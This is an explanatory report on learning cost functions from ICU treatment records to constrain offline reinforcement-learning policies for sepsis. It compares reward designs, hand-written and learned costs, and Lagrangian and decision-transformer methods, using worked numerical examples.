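# Learning cost functions from clinicians' treatment records to keep offline treatment policies away from dangerous actions

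## What does it mean to learn a treatment policy from hospital records?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In medicine, it usually learns from electronic records of what clinicians measured, what treatments they gave and how patients fared afterwards. The result is a treatment policy, a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each possible treatment, for every patient state or history. A policy trained only to maximize reward may recommend doses that clinicians rarely give. One remedy is to learn a separate cost function from clinicians' decisions, which scores how unsafe a treatment is, and to limit how much cost the policy may accumulate. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) built the main clinical example, the Constraint Transformer, in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement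 Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* and applied it to sepsis and mechanical ventilation.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. It affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and accounts for over a third of hospital deaths there, according to *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026). Besides treating the infection, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally set a target for mean arterial pressure (usually above 65 mmHg), give fluids until they bring no further improvement, then start a vasopressor if the shock persists. Patients whose blood pressure stays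 too low despite fluids are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. Sepsis became the standard test case for learning treatment policies from hospital records largely because doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

This report gives vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. A typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2, and Fang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as high. The report also uses the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which measures how badly the organs are failing, with higher scores being worse. Under the current definition, a suspected infection with a score of at least 2 counts as sepsis. Mortality rises steeply at scores above 6.

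### From a hospital stay to a trajectory

The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, an open-access, anonymised database of more than 60,000 intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Fang and colleagues select adults who meet the sepsis criteria and use only the first 72 hours after admission, divided into 4-hour time steps. When a time step has several readings of one variable, they average or sum them. They discard variables with many missing values and fill the remaining gaps using the most similar records.

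The state is what the record holds about the patient in one window, here 48 indicators that include age, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate, creatinine, urine output and the SOFA score. The action is the treatment in that window, coded here as two numbers, the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Suppose a patient arrives with a SOFA score of 8, receives 1,000 mL of fluid and a vasopressor that peaks at 0.15, and has a score of 7 four hours later. The score of 8 is part of the first state, the fluid and vasopressor are the action, and the score of 7 is part of the next state. The sequence of states and actions over the stay is the patient's trajectory, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

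Fang and colleagues use 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation. They treat the clinicians' records as expert trajectories, meaning examples of treatment that respects whatever safety rules clinicians follow. Their settings limit each trajectory to ten four-hour steps, or 40 hours, although 72 hours would fill eighteen steps.

The coding loses a lot of detail. A vasopressor that reached 0.5 for ten minutes and one that ran at 0.5 for four hours are coded as the same action, and an average blood pressure can hide a sharp drop. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen studies of the problem. Ten of them used only 4-hour steps, a convention Sun and Tang trace to a single influential 2018 paper. When they compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same patients, the policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps did best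 overall, but only in one of their two training set-ups and by small margins. They also take each action from the window after the one the state describes. Without a precaution like this, a blood pressure reading may result from the dose it is supposed to inform.

### Reward and return

The reward gives the policy its goal, as one number per time step. Fang and colleagues take theirs from earlier work and base it on the SOFA score:

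rₜ = −0.25 · tanh(SOFAₜ − 6) − 0.2 · (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ)

The tanh term penalises a score above 6 and rewards one below it. It flattens out quickly, so a score of 12 is penalised hardly more than a score of 9. The other term penalises a rise in the score and rewards a fall. The patient above, who went from 8 to 7, earns about −0.04 for that window. If the score had risen to 9, the reward would have been about −0.44. The formula doesn't include the dose, so two vasopressor doses that lead to the same scores earn the same reward, however risky one of them was.

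Because treatment acts with a delay, the policy maximises the return Σₜ γᵗrₜ, the sum of all rewards along the trajectory with later ones scaled down. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, the value in Fang and colleagues' experiments, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its weight. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.7 for sepsis patients from the same database to stress early treatment, which leaves such a reward about 3% of its weight. A policy is therefore optimal only for the reward and discount factor that people have chosen.

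### How much of the past counts

Most reinforcement learning makes the Markov assumption, which is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This means P(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where hₜ is the history of states and treatments up to and including the current state. A policy built on this assumption treats two patients with the same 48 numbers alike, even if one has been recovering for a day and the other getting worse.

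Fang and colleagues object that doctors also consider a patient's history, not just the current state. They plot the vasopressor doses that physicians gave to patients in the same recorded state and attribute the variation in dose to the patients' histories. The plot alone is fairly weak evidence for that explanation, since doctors also differ from one another and can see things at the bedside that the database leaves out. The general point is sound, though, and their reward, cost and policy all take the history as input.

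The Markov assumption can also account for more of a patient's history than the objection suggests. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that if the state is redefined as a summary of everything that has happened so far, the assumption may hold well enough. Sun and Tang do this with a recurrent neural network, which compresses the observations and treatments to date into 128 numbers. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where in the model to include history.

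### Learning without trying things out

In games and simulated robotics, a reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions, including unusual ones, and adjusting to the results. A program can't be allowed to try arbitrary vasopressor doses on patients in septic shock, so medical work relies on offline reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a fixed dataset alone.

This creates a difficulty that more computing power does not cure. Many methods estimate an action value Q(s, a), the return to expect if the patient in state s receives treatment a and the policy makes every later decision. Each recorded step, with its reward r and next state s′, pulls the estimate towards

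r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best treatment available next. The trouble lies in the maximum. It ranges over every possible treatment, including those that no clinician gave to any patient resembling s′, and for these the estimate is pure extrapolation. Some extrapolations come out too high by accident. The maximum picks out exactly those, and the update carries the error back to earlier states. A program that could experiment would try the overrated treatment and correct its estimate; an offline program never gets the correction. Riachi and colleagues, drawing on work by Fujimoto and others, note that the overestimation occurs even when the records come from an optimal policy.

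Many treatments are "out of distribution" in hospital records, meaning that they rarely or never occur for a given kind of patient. Even at eighteen windows each, 14,313 patients provide fewer than 260,000 pairs of state and action, which have to cover 48 indicators and two continuous doses. Some treatments are missing because clinicians sensibly avoid them. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2017 sepsis policy that recommended *less* aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its reward penalised high SOFA scores, and the records included many severely ill patients who received large amounts of fluid and vasopressor and still had high scores. The records contained no comparable patients who went untreated, so the program could not learn that withholding treatment would have been worse.

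### The AI Clinician and what followed

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) set the 4-hour convention and much of the rest of the standard setup. It grouped the patient data from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. It divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, giving 25 possible actions, and used a single reward at the end of the stay, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. On a second American database, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their policy had a higher value than the clinicians' own, and they found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Both findings come from patients whom clinicians treated without the system, so neither is a trial result.

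As a simple safeguard against out-of-distribution treatments, Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so the system could choose only among treatments that doctors had given reasonably often. This works with 750 states and 25 actions, but it does not extend easily to the neural-network methods that many other groups preferred. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had already replaced clustered states with continuous patient measurements, and Fang and colleagues closely follow its definition of the problem. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the AI Clinician's core algorithm with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can output any dose on a continuous scale. With continuous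 measurements and doses, hardly any exact combination of patient and dose occurs five times, so the program can no longer identify treatments to avoid by counting past cases.

Other studies examine how clinicians respond to such advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) did so using the AI Clinician itself, and Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) took up the question in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Routine use has lagged behind research. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) judged such bedside decision support "still far from reality", and the review *Medical world models* (2026) still calls for prospective validation of any policy derived from a learned model of patients.

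### Putting a limit on cost

Later methods stay close to the data in other ways. Sun and Tang, for example, estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment in a given state and block treatments whose probability falls below a threshold. This rule can block a harmless treatment because it is rare, and allow a fairly common one that is dangerous for a particular patient.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives danger a number of its own. Alongside the reward, each step now carries a cost cₜ, which depends on the treatment and on the patient's history, and the policy π has to solve

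maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ

where E stands for the expected value over patients treated under π. In words: of all the policies whose expected total cost stays within the cost limit κ, find the one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost is 1 for a dangerous dose and 0 for any other, and ignore discounting. A limit of κ = 0.1 then allows one dangerous dose per ten patients on average. Because the limit applies to the average, it does not protect each patient separately, and a policy can satisfy it while a few patients bear most of the cost.

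The formula does not specify where the cost comes from. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers it from expert trajectories, usually assuming the reward is known. The method searches for a cost function that is low for treatments clinicians gave and high for treatments that a reward-seeking policy would choose but clinicians avoided. Fang and colleagues do this from hospital records alone. They assume that the clinicians' decisions were optimal in both reward and safety, which they concede may not hold in practice.

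## Why not rely on a reward, or on limits written by hand?

Fang and colleagues measured how far a policy trained only on the SOFA-based reward strays from doctors' vasopressor doses. They trained the policy with the DDPG algorithm, in a set-up that Huang, Cao and Rahmani published for sepsis in 2022. For both the policy and the doctors, they counted how often doses, and changes in dose between two time points, exceeded certain thresholds.

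| Vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) | Physicians | DDPG policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% |

They chose 0.75 because an earlier study had associated higher doses with increased mortality. Abrupt changes in dose can also make blood pressure swing dangerously. Almost all of the policy's doses above 0.75 were also above 0.9, so when it chose a high dose, it seems to have gone mostly to the top of the range. About a quarter of the physicians' high doses were between 0.75 and 0.9.

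The policy probably made many more sudden dose changes than the physicians did, but the ratio of nearly nine to one is less certain. Doses can't be negative, so a change of more than 0.75 requires a dose above 0.75 before or after it, and each such dose can be part of at most two changes. If 7.44% of doses are that high, then in stays of ten time steps at most about 16.5% of changes can be that large. The reported 21.00% is above this maximum, so Fang and colleagues presumably counted doses and changes on different bases.

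### What the SOFA reward overlooks

The reward formula does not directly discourage such doses. In the earlier example, the fall in the SOFA score from 8 to 7 earned the same reward at any dose. Suppose the program estimates that a dose of 0.15 would lower the score by 1 point on average and a dose of 0.9 by 1.1 points. The estimated reward is then 0.02 higher for the larger dose, and a policy that maximises reward will choose it, even if the extra 0.1 point is only an estimation error.

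The score does take some account of drugs, since its cardiovascular component rises with the vasopressor dose (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026). In the version used in their paper *MedGym*, which presents a simulated test environment for treatment policies, the highest cut-off is 0.25, so the score barely separates a dose of 0.3 from one of 0.9.

The algorithm may be partly responsible, however. DDPG was developed for settings where a program can try out its actions, and it does not keep the policy close to recorded treatments. If it overestimated the value of rare doses, it could produce similar figures under a quite different reward. A fairer test of the reward needs an algorithm that stays near the data. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) used batch-constrained Q-learning for sepsis, which chooses only among treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give. Policies with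 standard hand-designed rewards still tended to recommend higher doses than a policy whose reward penalized treatment, so the choice of reward matters even when the algorithm stays near the data.

### Rewards based on death

One response is to drop the physiological score and reward survival, as the AI Clinician did by giving +100 for survival and −100 for death. Xu and colleagues argue that this signal is too noisy to learn from in intensive care. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, yet the program attributes the result to the decisions made during the stay. They call this "superstitious learning". The signal is also sparse. Their sepsis data run in hourly steps for up to three days, so a single reward may cover as many as 72 decisions.

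To test the argument, they trained policies on the records of 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, using the same algorithm but different rewards. One reward used only survival or death in intensive care, another used only the SOFA score, and a third combined outcome and physiology. They ran similar comparisons for mechanical ventilation (2,168 patients) and continuous dialysis (857 patients), with other databases and with measures suited to each treatment.

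The main measure was weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's return by giving more weight to recorded stays whose treatments the policy would probably have chosen too. For sepsis, the estimate was −45.3 with the death-only reward, −17.7 with the combination and −13.1 with the SOFA reward, compared with −54.5 for the clinicians' own decisions. The death-only reward also did worst of the three in ventilation. In dialysis it scored slightly higher than the other two, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

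The sepsis gap may look larger than it is. Xu and colleagues computed returns using a reward that a language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated. A policy that learned to improve physiology hour by hour may score well partly because this reward resembles its own. The two policies differed little in how often they agreed with clinicians, although agreement does not prove that the treatment was good. In decisions for patients who survived, the death-only policy chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor level as the clinicians 25.4% of the time, and the SOFA policy did so 27.5% of the time.

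Leaving death out of the reward carries a different risk. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, studied it in pain treatment, using 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV. They trained two policies to set hourly doses of opioids and of three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The reward at hour t of a stay lasting T hours was

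rₜ = −w₁ · (1/T) · (painₜ / maximum pain) − w₂ · m (the last term only in the final hour)

where m is 1 if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. One policy had w₂ = 0 and so aimed only to reduce pain. For the other, w₂ was ten times w₁. Ignoring discounting, one death then counts as much as ten whole stays in the worst possible pain.

Both policies stayed close to the clinicians' doses on average, because training penalised them for deviating. But for patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy gave more opioid and less propofol, while the policy that also counted deaths gave less opioid and steadier propofol. Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely the clinicians' doses in each test stay matched each policy. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), and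 closer agreement with the other policy with lower mortality (−0.316). Agreement with the policy that counted deaths was also more strongly associated with low pain.

The correlation between the pain-only policy and deaths may reflect which patients received doses like the policy's rather than what the doses did. Patients with many illnesses die more often under any treatment, and the pain-only policy followed the dosing patterns typical of those patients more closely. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that the policy would cause more deaths. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary.

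The two studies also differ on which deaths to count. Romero-Hernández and Camara include deaths after discharge to catch treatments that ease pain during the stay but do harm later. Xu and colleagues include only deaths in intensive care. They argue that a policy penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. More data alone would not settle this, since someone still has to decide how long after a treatment a death should count against it.

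### The case that a better reward is enough

None of this proves that danger needs a function of its own. A reward can include the dose, and the reward in medR, Xu and colleagues' method, does so. Its basic form is

rₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) − λC(aₜ)

Here Φ is a health score that rises as the patient's measurements approach normal, and C is a penalty for the intensity of treatment. If two doses lead to the same state, the larger one now receives a lower reward because its penalty is higher. The health score also gives less weight to readings that are hours old, and it shrinks over time so that a policy gains nothing by keeping a patient stable without improvement. A language model writes several candidate reward functions as code. The system then picks one by checking how well the rewards track recorded outcomes, the age of the data and the efficiency of treatment.

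In sepsis, the best medR policy scored −12.4 on the same measure, slightly better than the plain SOFA reward's −13.1 but within the margins of error. The advantage was clearer in ventilation, at about −19 against −25.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learn the whole reward from discharge summaries, which are doctors' accounts of a hospital stay. A language model uses each summary to score the stay from 1 (death after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

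The program then compares stays in pairs. It assigns a reward to every combination of patient state and treatment, adds these up over each stay to get a total R, and takes the probability that stay i went better than stay j to be

exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If the totals differ by 2, for example, the stay with the higher total has an 88% chance of being the better one. Training adjusts the rewards so that stays with higher scores get higher totals. A pair counts for more when its two scores are further apart and when both summaries deal closely with sepsis care.

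The resulting reward depends on both the dose and the patient. It penalises higher doses of fluid and vasopressor when the SOFA score is below 5, but favours moderate over minimal treatment when the score is above 15. This distinction is absent from the SOFA formula, and nobody had to specify it by hand.

Tan and colleagues tested the narrative-based reward on 25,370 stays, training each policy with the same algorithm and changing only the reward. They then compared patients' outcomes with how far clinicians departed from each policy, adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. Each one-standard-deviation increase in departure was associated with about 62% higher odds of death for the narrative-based policy, and about 65% for policies with a mortality reward or a reward combining SOFA, lactate and survival. But departure from the narrative-based policy had the strongest association with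 poorer recovery. The same increase was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, slower recovery from shock and heavier treatment. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, with smaller effects. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, which can't show what would happen if doctors followed the policy.

This is decent evidence that a good reward can discourage overtreatment. It doesn't fully address the failure that Fang and colleagues found, because Tan and colleagues sort vasopressor doses into five levels and count every dose in the top level as the same treatment. Their reward therefore can't distinguish a high dose from an extreme one. Finer levels could fix that. A harder problem is that a single reward combines benefit and danger into one total. A large enough expected recovery outweighs any penalty for the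 dose, and in medR, how large it must be depends on λ. A doctor can't tell from the total how much danger the policy allows.

### Limits written by hand

The simplest safeguard would be to cut every recommendation down to a fixed maximum. Fang and colleagues object that a cap of this sort ignores how much an individual patient can tolerate. They did, however, test a hand-written cost. Clinicians generally regard more than 2,000 mL of intravenous fluid in four hours, or a vasopressor dose above 1, as unsafe in sepsis. The cost function turns this into

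c = 1[fluid > 2000] + 1[vasopressor > 1]

where each term is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

With this cost in place, the policy almost stopped giving vasopressors. Its highest dose was 0.0011, about 1% of the lowest typical dose and far too little to treat shock. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the crudeness of the rule. It assigns the same cost to 2,001 mL as to 3,000 mL, so it doesn't discourage a large excess more than a small one. It also sets the same ceiling for every patient. A patient who can't tolerate vasopressors may have a safe maximum of zero, but the rule assigns no cost to a dose of 1. For a patient in severe shock, the ceiling could be too low.

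These are real faults, but they don't explain the near-zero doses. The rule assigns no cost to doses up to 1, so it treats a dose of 0.2 the same as no vasopressor. The ceiling isn't strict by clinical standards either, since the physicians exceeded even 0.9 in only 1.71% of cases. Something in the training must have pushed the doses close to zero. The training method, the Constrained Decision Transformer, learns from recorded stays to produce treatment that fits a requested total reward and total cost. When high reward and low cost were requested, it may have copied the stays of mildly ill patients who needed no vasopressor. Fang and colleagues don't test this or any other explanation. Their result is evidence against combining this rule with this training method, but only weak evidence against hand-written costs in general.

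They also gave medical background knowledge to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and had it design a cost function. GPT-4 kept both thresholds and added a third cost of 1 when the vasopressor dose has risen by more than a set amount since the previous window. If that amount is 0.75, a patient whose vasopressor dose rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and who receives 2,500 mL of fluid incurs a cost of 3 under GPT-4's rule and 2 under the original one.

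The added term subtracts the previous dose from the current one and penalizes only a large positive result. A drop from 0.9 to zero therefore gets no penalty, although Fang and colleagues name abrupt changes in either direction as a danger. With one of the four training methods, the rule still scored better than their learned cost on two of three measures.

### Rules that clinicians can inspect

A doctor who reads GPT-4's rule can find the missing case in a minute and correct it. Finding a similar gap in a neural network takes a lot of testing, which is the main argument for explicit rules.

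Wang and colleagues chose an explicit cost for MedGym. They built simulated versions of 770 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and had policies treat them. The reward is the negative of the SOFA score minus a penalty for vasopressor use, so treatment already carries a charge. A separate cost adds 1 for each of the following that applies at a decision point:

- blood lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more
- oxygen saturation of 88% or less
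- a vasopressor dose at or above a fixed cap

Lactate tends to build up when tissues get too little oxygen, and in patients with sepsis, a lasting rise in lactate is a sign of deterioration. Wang and colleagues keep the cost separate from the reward because the reward alone may not penalise dangerous states enough.

Their results give this some support. They compared policies that adjust treatment at fixed intervals with policies that also choose when to act next. For policies trained on groups of similar patients, flexible timing improved the average SOFA score slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but the share of time with lactate below 4.0 fell from 91.5% to 88.4%. For policies trained for individual patients, the score improved from 6.41 to 6.20, while that share fell from 97.5% to 96.0%. A single reward could have hidden this trade-off. However, the differences are small compared with the variation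 between patients, and each policy was trained only once.

A lactate threshold also differs from a dose threshold because it depends on the patient's condition, so a patient who arrives with a lactate of 6 incurs the cost whatever the doctors do. In MedGym the limit can still restrain dosing, because the simulator's physiological model assumes that vasopressors raise lactate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hospital records can't confirm how their simulated patients respond to treatments that the real patients never received.

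An explicit safety rule also makes it possible to state a stricter requirement than a limit on average cost. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, define a safe region of patient states and require

P(the patient stays in the safe region throughout) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, at least 95% of stays must have no violation at any point, which a limit on the average does not guarantee. The requirement also covers the hours between decisions, when nobody is adjusting the treatment. The paper proves that a suitably tightened limit at the decision times is enough to keep the whole stay safe with high probability. As a simplified example, if the limit were a lactate of 4.0 and lactate could rise by at most 0.5 before the next check, requiring 3.5 or less at every check would be enough. The guarantee depends on how well the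 region is chosen, but a clinician can at least examine the region and dispute it.

Explicit thresholds don't transfer easily from one problem to another. In MedGym, lactate counts as safe below 4.0 in the sepsis task but only below 2.0 in the acute low blood pressure task. Adapting such limits to individual patients would take many more rules, such as ones for kidney function, heart disease and earlier response to the drug. Clinicians make many of these adjustments at the bedside without writing them down, and Fang and colleagues hope to recover them from the doses in the records. But a cost function learned from those doses may also assign a low cost to the clinicians' habitual mistakes, which a written rule could forbid.

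## How does a cost steer the choice of treatment?

A cost function only scores treatments, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. To change what the policy recommends, training has to weigh the cost against the reward. The usual tool is the Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight until the policy keeps to the cost limit κ.

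The price is a number λ (lambda) that can't be negative. Training repeats two steps:

1. Holding λ fixed, find the policy with the highest expected reward minus λ times expected cost.
2. Estimate the expected cost of that policy. If it is above κ, raise λ. If it is below κ, lower λ, though never past zero.

Writing R(π) and C(π) for the expected total reward and cost under policy π, the two steps together solve

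min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ R(π) − λ · (C(π) − κ) ]

A simple version of the second step changes λ by η · (C(π) − κ), where η is a step size. The further the policy's cost exceeds the limit κ, the faster λ rises. If every policy's cost exceeds κ, λ never stops rising, and the reward eventually has almost no effect on the choice of policy.

### A choice of three doses

Suppose that all patients are alike and each receives a single dose. The last three columns show reward minus λ times cost.

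| Dose | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| High | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 |

Let κ be 0.2 and η be 0.5. At λ = 0 the high dose scores highest, and its cost is 0.8 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.4. The high dose still scores slightly higher than the others, so λ rises to 0.8. The medium dose then scores highest, and its cost equals the limit, so λ stays at 0.8.

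The medium dose is the best choice for any λ between 0.5 and 3, because λ is the least reward that each added unit of cost must bring. Moving from the low to the medium dose adds 0.6 of reward and 0.2 of cost, or 3 of reward per unit of cost, while moving from medium to high adds only 0.5 per unit. Mixing doses doesn't help here. Giving the high dose to one patient in five and the low dose to the rest also has an average cost of 0.2, but the average reward is 1.2 instead of 1.6.

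With κ = 0.6, no single dose has a cost exactly at the limit. The best policy gives half the patients the high dose and the other half the medium dose, for an average reward of 1.8. Each patient given the high dose incurs a cost of 1.0, well above 0.6, so a limit on average cost doesn't rule out dangerous actions.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft constraint. It becomes a hard constraint when κ equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have. In the example, that means κ = 0, which allows only the low dose. A hard constraint is difficult to combine with a learned cost, because a neural network rarely gives any treatment a cost of exactly zero. Setting κ to the lowest cost the network produces would rule out nearly everything clinicians do.

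### Constraint or fixed penalty?

For a given λ, the first step of the method is the same as using medR's reward, which subtracts a weighted penalty for intense treatment. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) notes that once λ is fixed, the constrained problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC. A developer who chose a penalty weight of 1 would also get the medium dose, which scores 1.4 against 1.0 for each of the others.

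The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight, λ, from round to round, whereas a fixed weight stays at the value the developer chose. If a change of units multiplies all the rewards by ten and the costs stay the same, a penalty weight of 1 gives the low, medium and high doses scores of 10, 15.8 and 19. The policy then recommends the high dose, although it is exactly as dangerous as before. Under the Lagrangian method, λ keeps rising by 0.4 a round and passes 5 after thirteen rounds, at which point the medium dose scores highest again. A developer could make the same correction by hand, but would have to notice the problem first. The right penalty weight is seldom obvious, because the coefficients of a reward like the SOFA formula are themselves choices.

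The survey gives a similar example with two routes to a goal. The shorter route earns a reward of 10 but passes through a place that experts avoid, and the longer one earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 for entering that place would explain the experts' choice, since it reduces the shorter route's total to 8.5. If the longer route later earns only 8, a program that learned the penalty takes the shorter route, while one that learned "never enter" still takes the longer one. "Never enter" is a hard constraint, and a soft limit can permit some use of the shorter route.

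There is also a case where a penalty can't determine the dose. At κ = 0.6, the right λ is 0.5, where the medium and high doses both score 1.5. A program that maximises the penalised reward could give the high dose to everyone, because only the limit itself requires an even split between the two.

A constraint is also easier to audit than a penalty. If a policy's average cost must be at most 0.2, a hospital that trusts the cost function can check new data to see whether the policy meets that limit. With only a penalty weight, such as 1, developers can still record the penalties separately and report their average, but nobody has decided in advance what average would be too high.

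### The cost of an untried policy

The second step requires estimating the expected cost of a policy that nobody has used on patients. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains why errors in this estimate matter more than errors in the reward. If a program overestimates every reward by the same amount, the best treatment still ranks first. Cost is different because training compares it with a fixed limit. In the example, where the limit κ is 0.6, if the program estimates the cost of the high dose at 0.6 instead of 1.0, it gives that dose to every patient. The estimated average cost is within the limit, but the true average is 1.0. Overestimating the cost makes the policy too cautious.

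Fang and colleagues combined their learned cost with four existing methods, which deal with this difficulty in different ways.

**BCQ-Lagrangian** adds λ to batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only treatments that clinicians were likely to give. This restriction also keeps the cost estimates closer to the data. The simple rule for updating λ uses only the accumulated overshoot, which can make λ swing back and forth. In the example with κ = 0.6, λ ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy flips between the medium and high doses. The version in the CDT paper updates λ with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that also uses the current overshoot and its rate of change, which can dampen such swings.

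For each combination of state and treatment, **COptiDICE** estimates the ratio of how often the new policy would produce it to how often it occurs in the records. Suppose clinicians gave the low dose to 40% of patients, the medium dose to 50% and the high dose to 10%. A policy that always gives the medium dose has a ratio of 2 for that dose and 0 for the others. If the medium dose has a cost of 0.2, the policy's expected cost is 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. A policy that always gives the high dose has a ratio of 10 for that dose, and its estimate is based on only a tenth of the records. COptiDICE discourages such policies by penalising ratios far from 1.

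Lee and colleagues found that a policy can still exceed the cost limit in use even when its estimated cost meets it. They therefore apply the limit to an upper estimate. The program reweights the records to make the policy's estimated cost as high as possible, while staying within a set distance of the original data, and compares this estimate with the limit, κ. This gives some protection against chance errors in a finite dataset, but it can't correct a cost function that scores the wrong things as dangerous.

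**VOCE** stands for variational optimisation with conservative estimation. As the name indicates, it uses deliberately cautious estimates, a common defence against treatments that look good only because the records contain little data on them. The settings Fang and colleagues list for it include a bound of 0.01 on how far probability distributions may diverge, but no cost limit.

**The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT)** is a sequence model, similar in design to the models that generate text. It learns to predict the next treatment from the history and two numbers: the total reward and the total cost still to come in that recorded stay. When the policy is in use, someone sets these numbers as targets, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of at most 10, so the method needs no weight on cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just incurred. If the first step has a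 cost of 3, the limit for the remaining steps is 7.

Some requested combinations of reward and cost are impossible. In the three-dose example, no patient can have a reward of 2.0 at a cost of 0.2, and a model without guidance might choose a dose that gives the reward but exceeds the cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore add artificial training examples that pair each impossible request with the recorded trajectory that has the highest reward within the requested cost. In this example, the request would lead to the medium dose.

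They tested the methods on five simulated robot tasks, scaling costs so that the limit was 1. CDT stayed below the limit in all five, with an average cost of 0.72. Without the artificial examples, its average cost rose to 1.54. BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in all five tasks, averaging 2.67, and COptiDICE exceeded it in three, averaging 2.96. Simply imitating the safe trajectories was also safe, with an average cost of 0.39, but it earned less reward than CDT (71 against 83, on a scale where 100 is the best trajectory in the data).

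These results favour CDT, but its own developers produced them using data that suited it. Liu, Guo and colleagues deliberately collected trajectories with a wide range of costs, so the model was trained on both cautious and reckless behaviour. Costs may vary less across hospital records, particularly when the cost function has been trained to assign low costs to those same records.

The cost CDT incurs can also differ from the cost requested. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In some tasks CDT exceeded the requested cost, in others it was far too cautious, and in others it did both, depending on the request. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the main part of the gap grows with the square of the trajectory's length and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving it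 would take four times as many patients. One assumption is that each action has a nearly certain result, which is unrealistic for patients in septic shock. To reduce the gap, they adjust the requests while cautiously trying out the policy, which can't be done with hospital records alone.

### Limits that can change after training

In BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE, developers must choose κ before training and retrain the policy to change it. CDT avoids this, and newer methods are designed to combine its flexibility with firmer control of cost.

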